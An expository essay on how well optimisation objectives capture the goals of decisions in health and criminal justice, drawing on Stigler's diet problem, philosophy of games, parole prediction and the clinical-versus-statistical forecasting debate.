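# How well optimisation objectives capture the goals of decisions in health and criminal justice

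## What does it mean to turn a decision into an optimisation problem?

Optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with finding the best choice among those available, where "best" means scoring highest (or lowest) on a quantity that someone has fixed in advance. Delivery companies use it to plan routes, and investors use it to build portfolios. Hospitals, insurers, courts and parole boards increasingly apply it to people, mostly through statistical models that predict what will happen to a patient or a defendant. A hospital may use a formula to rank patients for a programme with limited places, and a judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial may be given a computed risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions that used such scores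 in pretrial decisions.

Every formula of this sort makes one quantity, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. The goal of the decision is what people want it to achieve, and often nobody has written that down. Judging whether the objective captures the goal requires looking at each case and knowing something about how these formulas work.

### The working parts

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, a paper on the value judgements that go into such models, give the standard form:

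> maximise f(x)
> subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k
> and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, l

Here x is the decision, written as a list of numbers, one for each thing the decision-maker controls. The objective function f gives each list a single score. The g's and h's are constraints that every permitted choice must meet. For example, an inequality might require that spending minus the budget be zero or less, and an equation might require that the shares of a fund add up to one. The lists that meet every constraint form the feasible set, X, and the problem is to choose x from X to maximise f(x). This form also covers minimisation, because minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative.

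It matters a great deal whether a concern enters as a constraint or as part of the objective. A constraint rules out choices that fail it, but passing with room to spare earns a choice nothing extra. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats and otherwise maximises profit. The most profitable plan will tend to contain exactly the minimum. The objective has no such threshold, and any gain in f, however small, outweighs everything the formula leaves out.

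An optimisation problem also includes data, which represent the world in numbers. A transit model, for example, may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Solving the problem relies on these data but cannot show whether they are accurate.

### The cheapest adequate diet

The standard teaching example comes from economics. Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, remarked that many studies had recommended low-cost diets, yet nobody, so far as he knew, had worked out the least money that would buy the nutrients those studies called for. He took 77 foods for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had retail prices, and nine nutritional requirements from a 1943 report of the National Research Council. In symbols, with j running over the foods and i over the nutrients:

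> minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ
> subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i
> and xⱼ ≥ 0 for each food j

The decision xⱼ is how much of food j to buy in a year, cⱼ is its price, aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient i in one unit of it, and bᵢ is the year's requirement of that nutrient. Σⱼ means "add up over all the foods". Mathematicians call this a linear programme because the formula only multiplies quantities by fixed numbers and adds the results. "Programme" here means a plan of operations.

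Stigler knew of no direct way to solve such a problem. He eliminated foods that were worse in every respect than some mixture of other foods, then experimented with the rest. Garille and Gass (2001) revisited the problem and reprinted his answer at August 1939 prices. The daily amounts here are his yearly amounts divided by the number of days in a year.

| Food | Amount per year | Roughly per day | Cost per year |
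| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | 1 lb | $13.33 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | 12½ oz | $16.80 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | 5 oz | $4.11 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | a can every six days | $3.84 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | 1 oz | $1.85 |
| Total | | | $39.93 |

That is just under 11 cents a day, three quarters of it for flour and beans. At August 1944 prices, pancake flour and beef liver replaced the milk and beans, and the annual cost rose to $59.88.

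In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which finds the exact solution of a linear programme. Its first large test used Stigler's data. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the true minimum cost, $39.69. Stigler's diet, which he had found by guesswork, cost 24 cents more and included evaporated milk instead of beef liver.

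The shopping list is short because of the method rather than 1939 prices. In a linear programme of this kind, if any diet meets the requirements, at least one of the cheapest uses no more foods than there are requirements, so meeting nine nutrient requirements at the lowest cost never takes more than nine foods. Bassi (1976) repeated the calculation with sixteen requirements and July 1975 prices. The resulting diet contained seven foods and met seven of the requirements exactly, while supplying 308% of the vitamin B12 allowance. Neither the constraints nor the objective included variety, so the method did not select for it.

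Stigler knew that his diets ignored palatability, variety, the prestige of various foods and other cultural sides of eating. The cheap diets that professional dieticians recommended at the time cost two or three times as much as his because, as he explains in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), they allowed for these things. He wrote of his own diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who has written a book on the limits of optimisation, says of the flour and beans, "You wouldn't call that a diet." Garille and Gass call the problem a prime example of a model that describes the real situation faithfully but whose solution has a validity "close to zero".

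That verdict is right if the diet is meant as a menu, but the calculation has other uses. Stigler thought it useful to separate what the body needs from what taste and custom add, and economists still do so. *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) describes how international agencies now compute the least cost of a healthy diet every year, using targets for food groups where Stigler used nutrients. If people can't afford even the cheapest healthy diet, they need higher incomes or lower prices. If they can afford it but eat something else, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in their preferences or the time that cooking takes. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to leave taste out of the formula. An objective that is poor for planning meals can therefore be good for measuring affordability, so nobody can judge it without knowing what the answer is for.

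Dantzig later tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so he set up a programme with a limit of 1,500 calories a day and data on more than 500 foods. The new objective was to feel as full as possible, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it and its full weight therefore counted towards the objective. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and found the mixture too salty to drink. The nutritional requirements he had used set no limit on salt, which his doctor said was unnecessary because most people had the sense not to eat too much of it.

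Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he says is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. The next solution included two pounds of bran, and when he capped the bran, the one after that replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne then picked out the better ideas from the menus and put him on a diet she devised herself, on which he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar came from an error in the data, and the bouillon from a missing constraint. The bouillon is more instructive, because no nutritionist had thought the missing rule worth writing down. Wallingford and Masters (2025) note that early versions of the diet problem often set only lower limits on a few nutrients and so produced diets with extreme quantities of a few foods. Newer versions set upper and lower limits on more nutrients and give more varied and palatable diets. Dantzig could fix his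 model quickly because he saw each menu before he ate it and could tell that it was absurd, but a faulty ranking of patients or defendants is seldom so obviously wrong.

### Where prediction comes in

Optimisation in medicine and criminal justice usually involves a prediction model, because a doctor cannot look up whether a patient will have a heart attack the way Stigler could look up the protein in a pound of beans.

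One example is the decision to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to someone who has no heart disease. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, tells doctors to estimate the patient's risk with a tool called QRISK3. The model's features are the facts that go into the tool, including migraine, severe mental illness and the use of corticosteroids. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model predicts, here cardiovascular disease within ten years. The construct is what the decision-maker really wants to know, and the target variable stands in for it. The two match closely for heart disease, but they may not for "need for care" or "danger to the public", since no database records either directly.

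Building the model is itself an optimisation problem. The "decision" here is a set of numbers in the model that determine how much each feature counts, and the objective is to make the total error on past cases as small as possible. A loss function measures how bad each error is. Under squared error, a predicted risk of 10% gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.01 if the patient stays healthy and 0.9² = 0.81 if the patient falls ill. Other loss functions weight the same errors differently and can lead to different models. Laufer and colleagues observe that modellers sometimes choose a loss function just because it is easy to compute with. For QRISK3, the past cases were the records of 7.89 million patients in English general practices, with another 2.67 million set aside for testing, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (2017).

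The finished model gives each person a risk score, which Liu and colleagues write as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the outcome Y occurs given that the person's features X have the values x. (By convention, x now stands for the features rather than the decision.) To turn this score into a decision, someone has to add a threshold t and a rule, typically "act if R(x) is greater than t". For statins, NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2015), updated in 2025, sets the threshold at a ten-year risk of 10% or more, and leaves the final choice to the patient after a discussion of risks and benefits.

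Liu and colleagues point out that thresholds have two common origins. One is scarcity. A programme with fifty places takes the people with the fifty highest scores, so the fiftieth-highest score becomes the threshold. The other is a weighing of errors. Suppose that acting on someone who would have been fine does harm a, and that failing to act on someone who needed it does harm b. For a person with risk R, acting has an expected harm of (1 − R)a and doing nothing has an expected harm of Rb. Acting is better when Rb > (1 − R)a, which rearranges to R > a/(a + b). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 10%. The sizes of the two harms are value judgements, which cannot be derived from patient records.

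### Four places where a goal can be lost

Before the goal of a decision leads to an action, several people choose which data to use, what to predict, how to score errors and what to maximise. The goal can be lost at four points in particular.

1. The measure of accuracy does not match the decision. A plain count of errors puts a missed case of sepsis, which can kill within days, level with a false alarm that a nurse can rule out at the bedside.
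2. The target variable does not match the construct. Health insurers looking for the patients in greatest need of care have used models that predict medical costs, because billing records contain costs.
3. The institution uses a prediction where it needs a treatment effect, the difference that acting would make to a person's outcome. The defendants most likely to miss a court date may not be the ones whom supervision would help to turn up.
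4. The objective omits some of the goals or gives them the wrong weight. A bail formula that minimised re-arrests before trial and did nothing else would score best if judges jailed every defendant.

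## What makes a game's goal so clear, and do courts and hospitals share it?

In golf, whoever completes the course in the fewest strokes wins. Every player knows this before starting, and the stroke count decides the match directly rather than standing in for some other quantity. As an optimisation problem, golf would be "minimise strokes, subject to the rules", which includes everything that determines who wins. Few decisions about patients or defendants have such a clear and complete objective. Philosophers who study games have explained where this clarity comes from, and their explanation offers a way to check how closely a bail hearing or a choice of treatment resembles a game.

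### Suits's definition

The best-known account comes from Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada. *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) starts from work, which it treats as the search for the most efficient means to a goal one already has. Golf is inefficient by that standard, because a person who only wanted a ball in a hole would walk over and drop it in. But once golfers have accepted the clubs and the distance, they play as efficiently as they can, so the inefficiency must lie in the rules they have agreed to.

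Suits named the parts of his definition in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) and kept those names in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). The names come from *ludus*, the Latin word for game.

- The prelusory goal is the state of affairs that a player tries to bring about, described without the game's rules. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
- The lusory means are the ones that the rules permit. A golfer may hit the ball with a club from wherever it lies.
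- The constitutive rules exclude more efficient means. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway, or use a ball with a homing device that makes every shot a hole in one.
- The lusory attitude is the player's reason for accepting such rules. Golfers accept them because without them there would be no golf to play.

His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

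To win a game, a player must reach its prelusory goal by permitted means. A boxer who shoots his opponent through the head has reached the prelusory goal of putting him on the floor for a count of ten, but he has not won the match.

Suits uses a story about a murder to show that the lusory attitude separates games from other activities with goals and restrictive rules. Professor Threat is about to kill the sleeping Professor Snooze. A colleague with a loaded pistol could stop Threat by shooting him, but believes that killing is always wrong, tries to grab the weapon instead, and arrives too late. The rescue has a goal and a rule that excludes the most efficient means, and the rescuer would not count it a success if he broke the rule. Suits says that it is still not a game, because the rescuer has a reason for the rule that lies outside the activity. Suits then changes one detail, so that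 the colleague recognises no rule against killing but limits himself to non-lethal means anyway, and he says that this colleague is playing a game because he accepts the limit just to make that kind of attempt possible.

### Why a score can be exact

In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes achievement play from striving play. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money for a professional poker player. A striving player wants the struggle, and adopts the goal of winning in order to experience it. A person can play for both reasons at once.

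Nguyen takes some of his evidence that striving play exists from his own life. He and his wife took up racquetball to keep fit, and he tries as hard as he can in every match. But he would refuse free lessons, because pulling ahead of her would spoil the matches for both of them. The refusal makes sense only if his interest in winning lasts no longer than the match. He also points to party games such as Twister, where the players have to try to stay upright but the fun comes when they fall over.

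Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, calls these short-lived aims disposable ends. Friends open a new board game and read that whoever collects the most green tokens will win. Half an hour later they care intensely about green tokens, and when the game ends they put the tokens away and stop caring. Players have to be wholehearted about the aim while the game lasts. Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept slipping him money so that he could go on beating him. Nguyen thinks the story is funny because the boy has misunderstood how games work. Camp, in a discussion of Nguyen's view, notes that people also adopt temporary aims outside games, often taking up knitting or cooking for the sake of their health or for company. Games differ from these pursuits in that someone designs the aim.

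Reiner Knizia, a veteran German board game designer, regards the scoring system as his most important tool because it creates the players' motives. If he decides that green tokens count towards victory and gold ones do not, he can't be wrong, because green tokens had no value beforehand for the score to misstate. The game may be dull, but the score will still identify the winner correctly. The target variable of a hospital prediction model stands in for a construct, such as need for care, whereas a token count doesn't stand in for anything. If Stigler's diet problem were treated purely as a puzzle, it would be like the token count, and nobody could object to the flour and beans in its solution.

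Even in a game, an exact score covers only part of what matters. Nguyen distinguishes the target players aim at during a game from their purpose in playing it. Someone who starts a round of Charades for fun but plays so aggressively that everyone else is miserable may win and still defeat the purpose. In optimisation terms, points were the objective and a pleasant evening was the goal. The rules of Charades determine who has the most points but not whether the evening went well.

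### Objections to the definition

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of a concept with no single definition. He held that games resemble one another as members of a family do, in overlapping ways, with no one feature common to all. He told his readers to look and see, and Suits retorted that Wittgenstein himself "saw very little". Sandis, who quotes the retort in *Family Games*, thinks that Wittgenstein's critics dispute him on the wrong point, and *On the Concept of a Game* argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has a good reply in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), which is that a few mismatches with the English word "game" would not matter much if the definition picks out a unified and interesting kind of activity. That is enough for a comparison with courts and hospitals, because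 the comparison requires only an account of what golf and chess have in common.

Make-believe is a more serious problem for Suits's account. Children playing cops and robbers have no finish line and no score. Suits answered that they resemble two people keeping up a table-tennis rally, who cannot win but can fail, and that the children aim to keep the story going for as long as possible. He developed the idea in several chapters of *The Grasshopper* that Tillman, in *Suits on make-believe games*, finds uncharacteristically unclear. Nguyen, in *The Forms and Fluidity of Game Play*, replies that children often clutch their chests and pretend to die, which ends the story early and makes it better. If they only wanted it to last, they could, as Hurka suggested, chase each other round in a circle at the same speed. Nguyen concludes that striving and make-believe are separate forms of play and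 that Suits described only striving. He seems right, in which case Suits's account still fits golf and chess but does not cover every game, as Suits claimed it did.

Under Suits's wording, professionals who play only for money can still have the lusory attitude. As Hurka explains, such a golfer wants to play golf in order to be paid, and accepts the rules in order to play golf, whether or not he loves the difficulty. An older definition, which Hastings Rashdall endorsed in 1907, describes sport as overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them, which would imply that this golfer was not playing golf.

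Players under duress challenge the requirement that players accept a game's rules voluntarily. In *Squid games and the lusory attitude* (2022), Reiland takes his example from the television series *Squid Game*, in which people deep in debt play children's games and guards shoot the losers. Most of them are clearly playing, yet they are not free to leave once a game has begun. Reiland therefore drops the voluntary requirement. In his version, somebody must put the rules in force because they make the activity possible, and that person can be an armed organiser. He applies the same analysis to closed-book exams. Students could answer the questions more easily with the book open, but the teacher forbids it so that there can be a closed-book exam. When Hurka once asked Suits whether an exam was a game, Suits said yes. Reiland agrees, and thinks this sounds odd only because students have to play.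 His revision is persuasive, and it matters for courts because defendants do not choose their hearings either.

There remains the question of why playing is worth anything if the goal is trivial. Hurka's answer is difficulty. In his simplified model, every goal that a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for each goal beneath it that served as a means. Suppose someone reaches a top goal through two middle goals, and reaches each of those through two lower ones. The top goal has six others beneath it and so counts for seven, each middle goal counts for three, and each of the four lowest counts for one:

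> 7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 17

Seven unconnected successes would score only seven. The sum does not depend on what the top goal is, so getting a ball into a hole can be part of something valuable.

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's paper, John Tasioulas holds that the primary good in games is play itself, not achievement. Nguyen gives more weight to aesthetic experience, such as the sense that one's abilities only just match the task, and notes that on his view even an easy game can be good. None of the three thinks the value lies in the ball being in the hole. Hurka adds that this makes games a lesser good than some equally difficult work. If pressing a button cured every disease, people could still perform today's medical procedures as a game, and the game would be hard and worth playing, but it would lack the value of curing somebody.

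### A bail hearing and a treatment decision

Nguyen remarks that therapy and cancer research are usually not striving games, because people do them for their results. He does not develop the point. Applying Suits's definition feature by feature to bail, or to the choice of a statin, goes beyond what these philosophers wrote.

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. The judge usually wants the defendant to return to court and to harm nobody in the meantime. A doctor who offers a statin wants to spare the patient a heart attack or a stroke. We can describe these aims without mentioning rules, just as we can describe a ball in a hole, so they have the form of prelusory goals. Unlike getting a ball into a hole, though, these aims mattered to people before there were any rules. High stakes alone do not rule out a game, however, since Suits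 was prepared to call a rescue a game even with Snooze's life at risk.

Courts also forbid efficient means. Jailing every defendant would secure nearly perfect attendance at trial, but due process forbids it. Due process is the set of procedures a state must follow before it takes away someone's liberty, and it requires that defendants hear the accusation and have a chance to answer it. Similarly, a doctor might prevent more heart attacks by secretly adding statins to patients' food than by asking first, but the rules on consent forbid that. In both settings, as in golf, breaking the rule spoils the result. A court that jails someone unlawfully has not done its job well, even if the defendant then turns up for trial.

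The resemblance so far is closer than one might expect, but the rules exist for different reasons. Golfers leave the ball where it lies so that there can be a game of golf. Legislators created the right to a hearing to protect defendants from mistakes and arbitrary power, much as the rescuer's rule against killing protects Threat. The nearest case in the literature on games is a speed limit. Hurka asked why a driver who keeps to 60 kilometres an hour only to avoid a ticket is not playing a game, when a golfer who keeps the rules only for money is. Reiland answered that the authorities set speed limits to make driving safer, not to make a new activity possible. His answer also fits due process and consent, though he does not mention them.

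Medicine doesn't need special rules against much of what it excludes. Suits observes that cutting off someone's head would decisively cure a toothache, but people rule it out because of its other consequences.

Another of his examples can be used to test whether an activity is a game. Someone who wants to solve a maze will decline a lift from a friend in a helicopter, while someone who only wants to get out will accept. A doctor who could prevent heart attacks with a cheap pill that had no side effects would use it, and a court that could bring every defendant back for trial with a text message would send it, because neither values the difficulty for its own sake. Shortages don't turn the work into a game either. Hurka describes a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer regrets having to use an inefficient method, and so do the staff of a hospital with too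 few beds.

The most obvious difference between defendants and golfers is that defendants have no choice about taking part, but this is less important than it seems. If Reiland is right, an activity can be a game even for people who are forced into it. The contrast is also less clear for patients. Many of them chose to see the doctor, and NICE leaves the decision about statins to them, but none of them chose to be at risk of a heart attack. Compulsion does make a bad objective more harmful, because defendants can't rewrite the rule or leave, as friends can when they find a game's scoring rule silly.

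Players can drop a game's aims when it ends, but the aims of a hearing still matter after the case is over. A defendant who lost a job while in jail, for example, is still out of work. Nguyen notes that two tennis players want exactly the same thing, which is part of what makes games so restful. A defendant, a prosecutor and a victim may each want something different from a bail hearing, and there is no rule book to settle whose measure of success is correct.

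### From "not a game" to "not optimisable"

Hearings and treatments are not games, but that alone does not rule them out as optimisation problems. Delivery routing, for example, is not a game but suits optimisation very well. A parcel company wants its vans to cover as few miles as possible, subject to every parcel arriving on time and no van carrying more than it can hold. Customers want their parcels whatever the rules are, and no rule keeps the vans off the shortest road just for the sake of the driving, so routing is not a game on Suits's definition or on Reiland's.

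Suits gives an example, although he was not writing about mathematics. Smith wants to get from A to C for a concert and sees no reason why anyone should stop him from taking the quickest route, through B. Jones supports the ban on B because he is in a race that depends on it. Smith is not playing a game, but he has a textbook shortest-route problem. Suits describes work as the search for the most efficient means to a goal, which also describes optimisation quite well. On that reading, optimisation fits work at least as well as it fits games.

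The inference also fails in the other direction, because some games have goals that no formula could easily score. In *Sign*, a role-playing game that Nguyen admires, the players sit in silence, invent a sign language, and each try to convey a private truth, such as the fear of becoming like one's parents. Nguyen has added a house rule that nobody may reveal the truths afterwards, so players who have tried hard to succeed never find out whether they did.

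An objective works well when the goal is clear and the available numbers track it. Designers can give a game such a goal simply by choosing one. A parcel company has one because miles and hours make up much of what it pays for, though mileage doesn't account for driver fatigue or noise near homes, which a careful planner would handle with constraints. Parts of medicine and criminal justice might have such goals too. Each decision has to be examined individually, because the fact that it isn't part of a game doesn't show whether it has such a goal.

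In a game with a designed score, the rules define success, so the player with the winning score has succeeded. Outside games, success depends on what happens to people, and an objective is someone's description of that success, which may be wrong. Whoever proposes the objective should therefore give some evidence that a better score goes with a better outcome. Nguyen worries that people who enjoy the clarity of games will come to expect it everywhere and stop asking for that evidence. This can lead to what he calls value capture, in which a simplified score replaces the richer values that people started with.

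Evidence of whether a decision worked is also much easier to get in some fields than in others. A parcel company knows by evening which parcels arrived. A doctor whose patient takes a statin and stays well can't tell whether the drug was the reason, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

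## Do formulas decide better than experts, and who sets the test?

Parole is a good setting for comparing experts with formulas because a parole board can find out what became of the prisoners it released. Researchers compare how often experts and formulas correctly predict the outcomes of the same cases. They have done this for almost a century in prisons, hospitals and universities, and formulas have been at least as accurate as experts in most of these studies.

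### Burgess's parole table

The earliest known contest between formulas and experts came out of a parole scandal in Illinois, recounted in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026). In 1926 prisoners murdered a deputy warden during an escape, and police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission, and one member, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, worked out a way to predict who would violate parole.

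Burgess picked 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job. A fact earned one point if it favoured success and nothing if it didn't, and the score was the sum. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, one offended again. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists:

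| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count, with ten points as the pass mark | 86% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a slightly different account. They report 3,000 parolees and three psychiatrists, where Recht reports 1,000 and two, and say the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the count produced a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists had the advantage of being able to skip the hardest cases by calling them uncertain.

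The count was still wrong about half of the men it marked as likely violators. A board that refused parole to all of them would have kept in prison many men who would not have violated it. Burgess also studied only men who had been paroled, so his data couldn't show how the men the board turned down would have behaved.

The count also didn't measure everything that parole was for. Illinois sentences at the time left the release date open, and the board was supposed to judge whether a prisoner had reformed. Stevenson and Cox point out that nearly all of Burgess's facts dated from around the time of sentencing. Only the man's punishment record in prison could have reflected reform. Burgess also recorded each man's "social type", with categories such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and Stevenson and Cox argue that his tool's ranking of people from normal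 to incorrigible came from eugenics, though they don't think such origins automatically discredit the tools that courts use now.

### Meehl's question and the studies since

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies of this sort. He asked whether an expert or a formula predicts more accurately on average when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether or not a parolee offends again. Recht stresses that Meehl did not want to abolish clinicians, whom he thought indispensable for open-ended questions. The data could include clinicians' interview notes and ratings of behaviour as long as both sides had them, because Meehl was comparing two ways of combining facts, in the head and by a fixed rule.

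A 1941 study by Wittman, described by Grove and Meehl, compared a formula with psychiatric staff in predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings based on the kind of impressions that staff used every day, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The weights came from a reading of earlier studies rather than a calculation. Over all 343 patients, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% and the staff for about 45%.

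The largest tally is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 136 earlier studies of health and behaviour. It found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who published the main results early, counted a win as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of forecasts correct. By that standard, formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more. Years of training and experience made almost no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Recht's summary of a later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) shows a similar pattern. Of 48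 predictions, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians.

Newer evidence from medicine is less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' and models' predictions of how patients would fare. One measure was discrimination, which is how often a patient who had the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than a patient who didn't. The median was 73% for models and 71% for doctors, where guessing would give 50%. Of 124 comparisons, 31 favoured models, 35 favoured doctors and 58 showed no significant difference. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence that doctors predict as well as models, but it is enough to cast doubt on the claim that formulas always predict better in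 medicine.

Models did better on calibration, although only four studies compared it. Predictions are well calibrated if, for example, the event happens to about 20% of the people given a 20% risk. Calibration matters a great deal when a decision uses a threshold. A doctor who ranks patients perfectly but estimates everyone's risk at double its true value would offer statins to people at 5% risk when the threshold is 10%.

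### Why the best forecast is a rate

Recht explains the formulas' success with an argument from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Take N people. For person i, the forecaster sees some recorded data and makes a prediction pᵢ. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a given loss function S(p, y), the forecaster wants the average penalty to be small:

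> L = (1/N) Σᵢ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Now sort the people into groups whose recorded data are identical. Under Meehl's rules the forecaster has nothing else to go on, so everyone in the group with data x gets the same prediction, p(x). Let nₓ be the number of people in that group and qₓ the share of them to whom the event happened. Adding up the penalties group by group gives

> L = Σₓ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)]

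Each pair of square brackets contains the prediction for only one group, so we can choose the best prediction for each group separately. The only fact the brackets contain about the people in a group is qₓ, which is how often the event happened in that group, so the best prediction depends only on qₓ, whatever the loss function.

Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, makes this concrete. For a group with rate q, the expression in brackets is

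> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the other term is smallest when p = q. If a quarter of the parolees with a certain record offended again, the best forecast for each of them is 25%.

Forecasters don't know these rates in advance, so they estimate them from past cases and hope that the future will be similar. They also have too few cases to estimate a rate for every combination of facts. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million combinations, but his sample had only 3,000 men. Adding up the points reduced the combinations to 22 possible scores. Populations also change, so a table becomes less accurate unless somebody updates it. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. Illinois adopted Burgess's method in 1933, and one of its prisons was still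 using the same version in the 1950s.

Recht goes too far in concluding that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition". The algebra identifies the best possible forecast from a given set of data. It doesn't show that a particular formula will come closer to that forecast than a particular psychiatrist, and Burgess didn't try to optimise his one-point-per-fact scoring. The algebra also doesn't explain why experts with extra information so often failed to beat the formulas. The studies suggest the reason is that people are bad at combining facts.

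Experts probably make some of their errors because they are inconsistent, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same data. Suppose the true rate in a group is 0.9, and an expert predicts 0.8 for half of its members and 1.0 for the other half, for no good reason. The expert is right on average, but the Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.10.

### The professor's broken leg

Sometimes an expert has a good reason to depart from a statistical table. In Meehl's best-known example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table doesn't record, and anyone who knows about it should put the chance of him going near zero.

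Suppose we follow the professor for ten Fridays, and he goes on all of them except the one with the broken leg.

| Forecaster | Total squared error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 0.9 | 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Says 0 on the broken-leg Friday, otherwise 0.9 | 9 × 0.01 + 0 = 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Says 0 on the broken-leg Friday and on one Friday when he goes, otherwise 0.9 | 8 × 0.01 + 0 + 1 = 1.08 | 0.108 |

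An expert who departs from the table only for the broken leg has a tenth of the table's error, but one further, unjustified exception makes the expert less accurate than the table alone. Changing a forecast from 0.9 to 0 reduces the squared error by 0.81 when the expert is right and increases it by 0.99 when the expert is wrong, so the change lowers the average error only if the expert is right more than 55% of the time.

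Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting "broken legs", the unusual facts that make a statistical table wrong about a particular patient. But he ended his book with the words "always the actuary will have the final word," because this skill can also be measured. When a clinician says that a patient is different, we can check how often the clinician has been right when saying so before. If that record is worse than the table's, Meehl argued, we should use the table's prediction.

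A hospital could let doctors overrule a risk score, ask them to record when they do, and check the results a year later. The record would cover all of a doctor's exceptions together, so it would be useful even if each kind were too rare to analyse separately. I find this approach hard to fault when outcomes can be observed. It works much less well when the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome, which is a central difficulty in comparing judges with algorithms on bail.

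### What the choice of score settles

In the earlier example, a quarter of the parolees offended again. Under squared error, the best forecast for each of them is 25%. If the forecaster must say yes or no and all mistakes count equally, the best answer is "no" for all of them, because that is right three times out of four. If a missed offence counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the best answer is "yes" for all of them, because 25% is above the 10% threshold which that weighting implies. The men and their records are the same in all three cases. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people choose how to score decisions, they have settled which procedure is best, and finding it is a mechanical job.

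Some critics reject averages as a test of individual predictions. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport thought that he either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave a good answer to this kind of argument. If every patient is unique, a doctor's own experience is no guide to treatment either, since it also comes from other patients. Allport's point would help an expert who knew all the causes, but parole boards and doctors don't know them all.

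Recht objects more modestly that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that actuarial scoring leaves out, and he warns against taking away their discretion carelessly. The warning is fair, but metrical determinism doesn't show that experts serve those benefits well, or better than formulas do, because its derivation contains no term for anything outside the score. For example, a psychiatrist who forecasts parole violations badly may be giving weight to mercy or may lack skill at forecasting.

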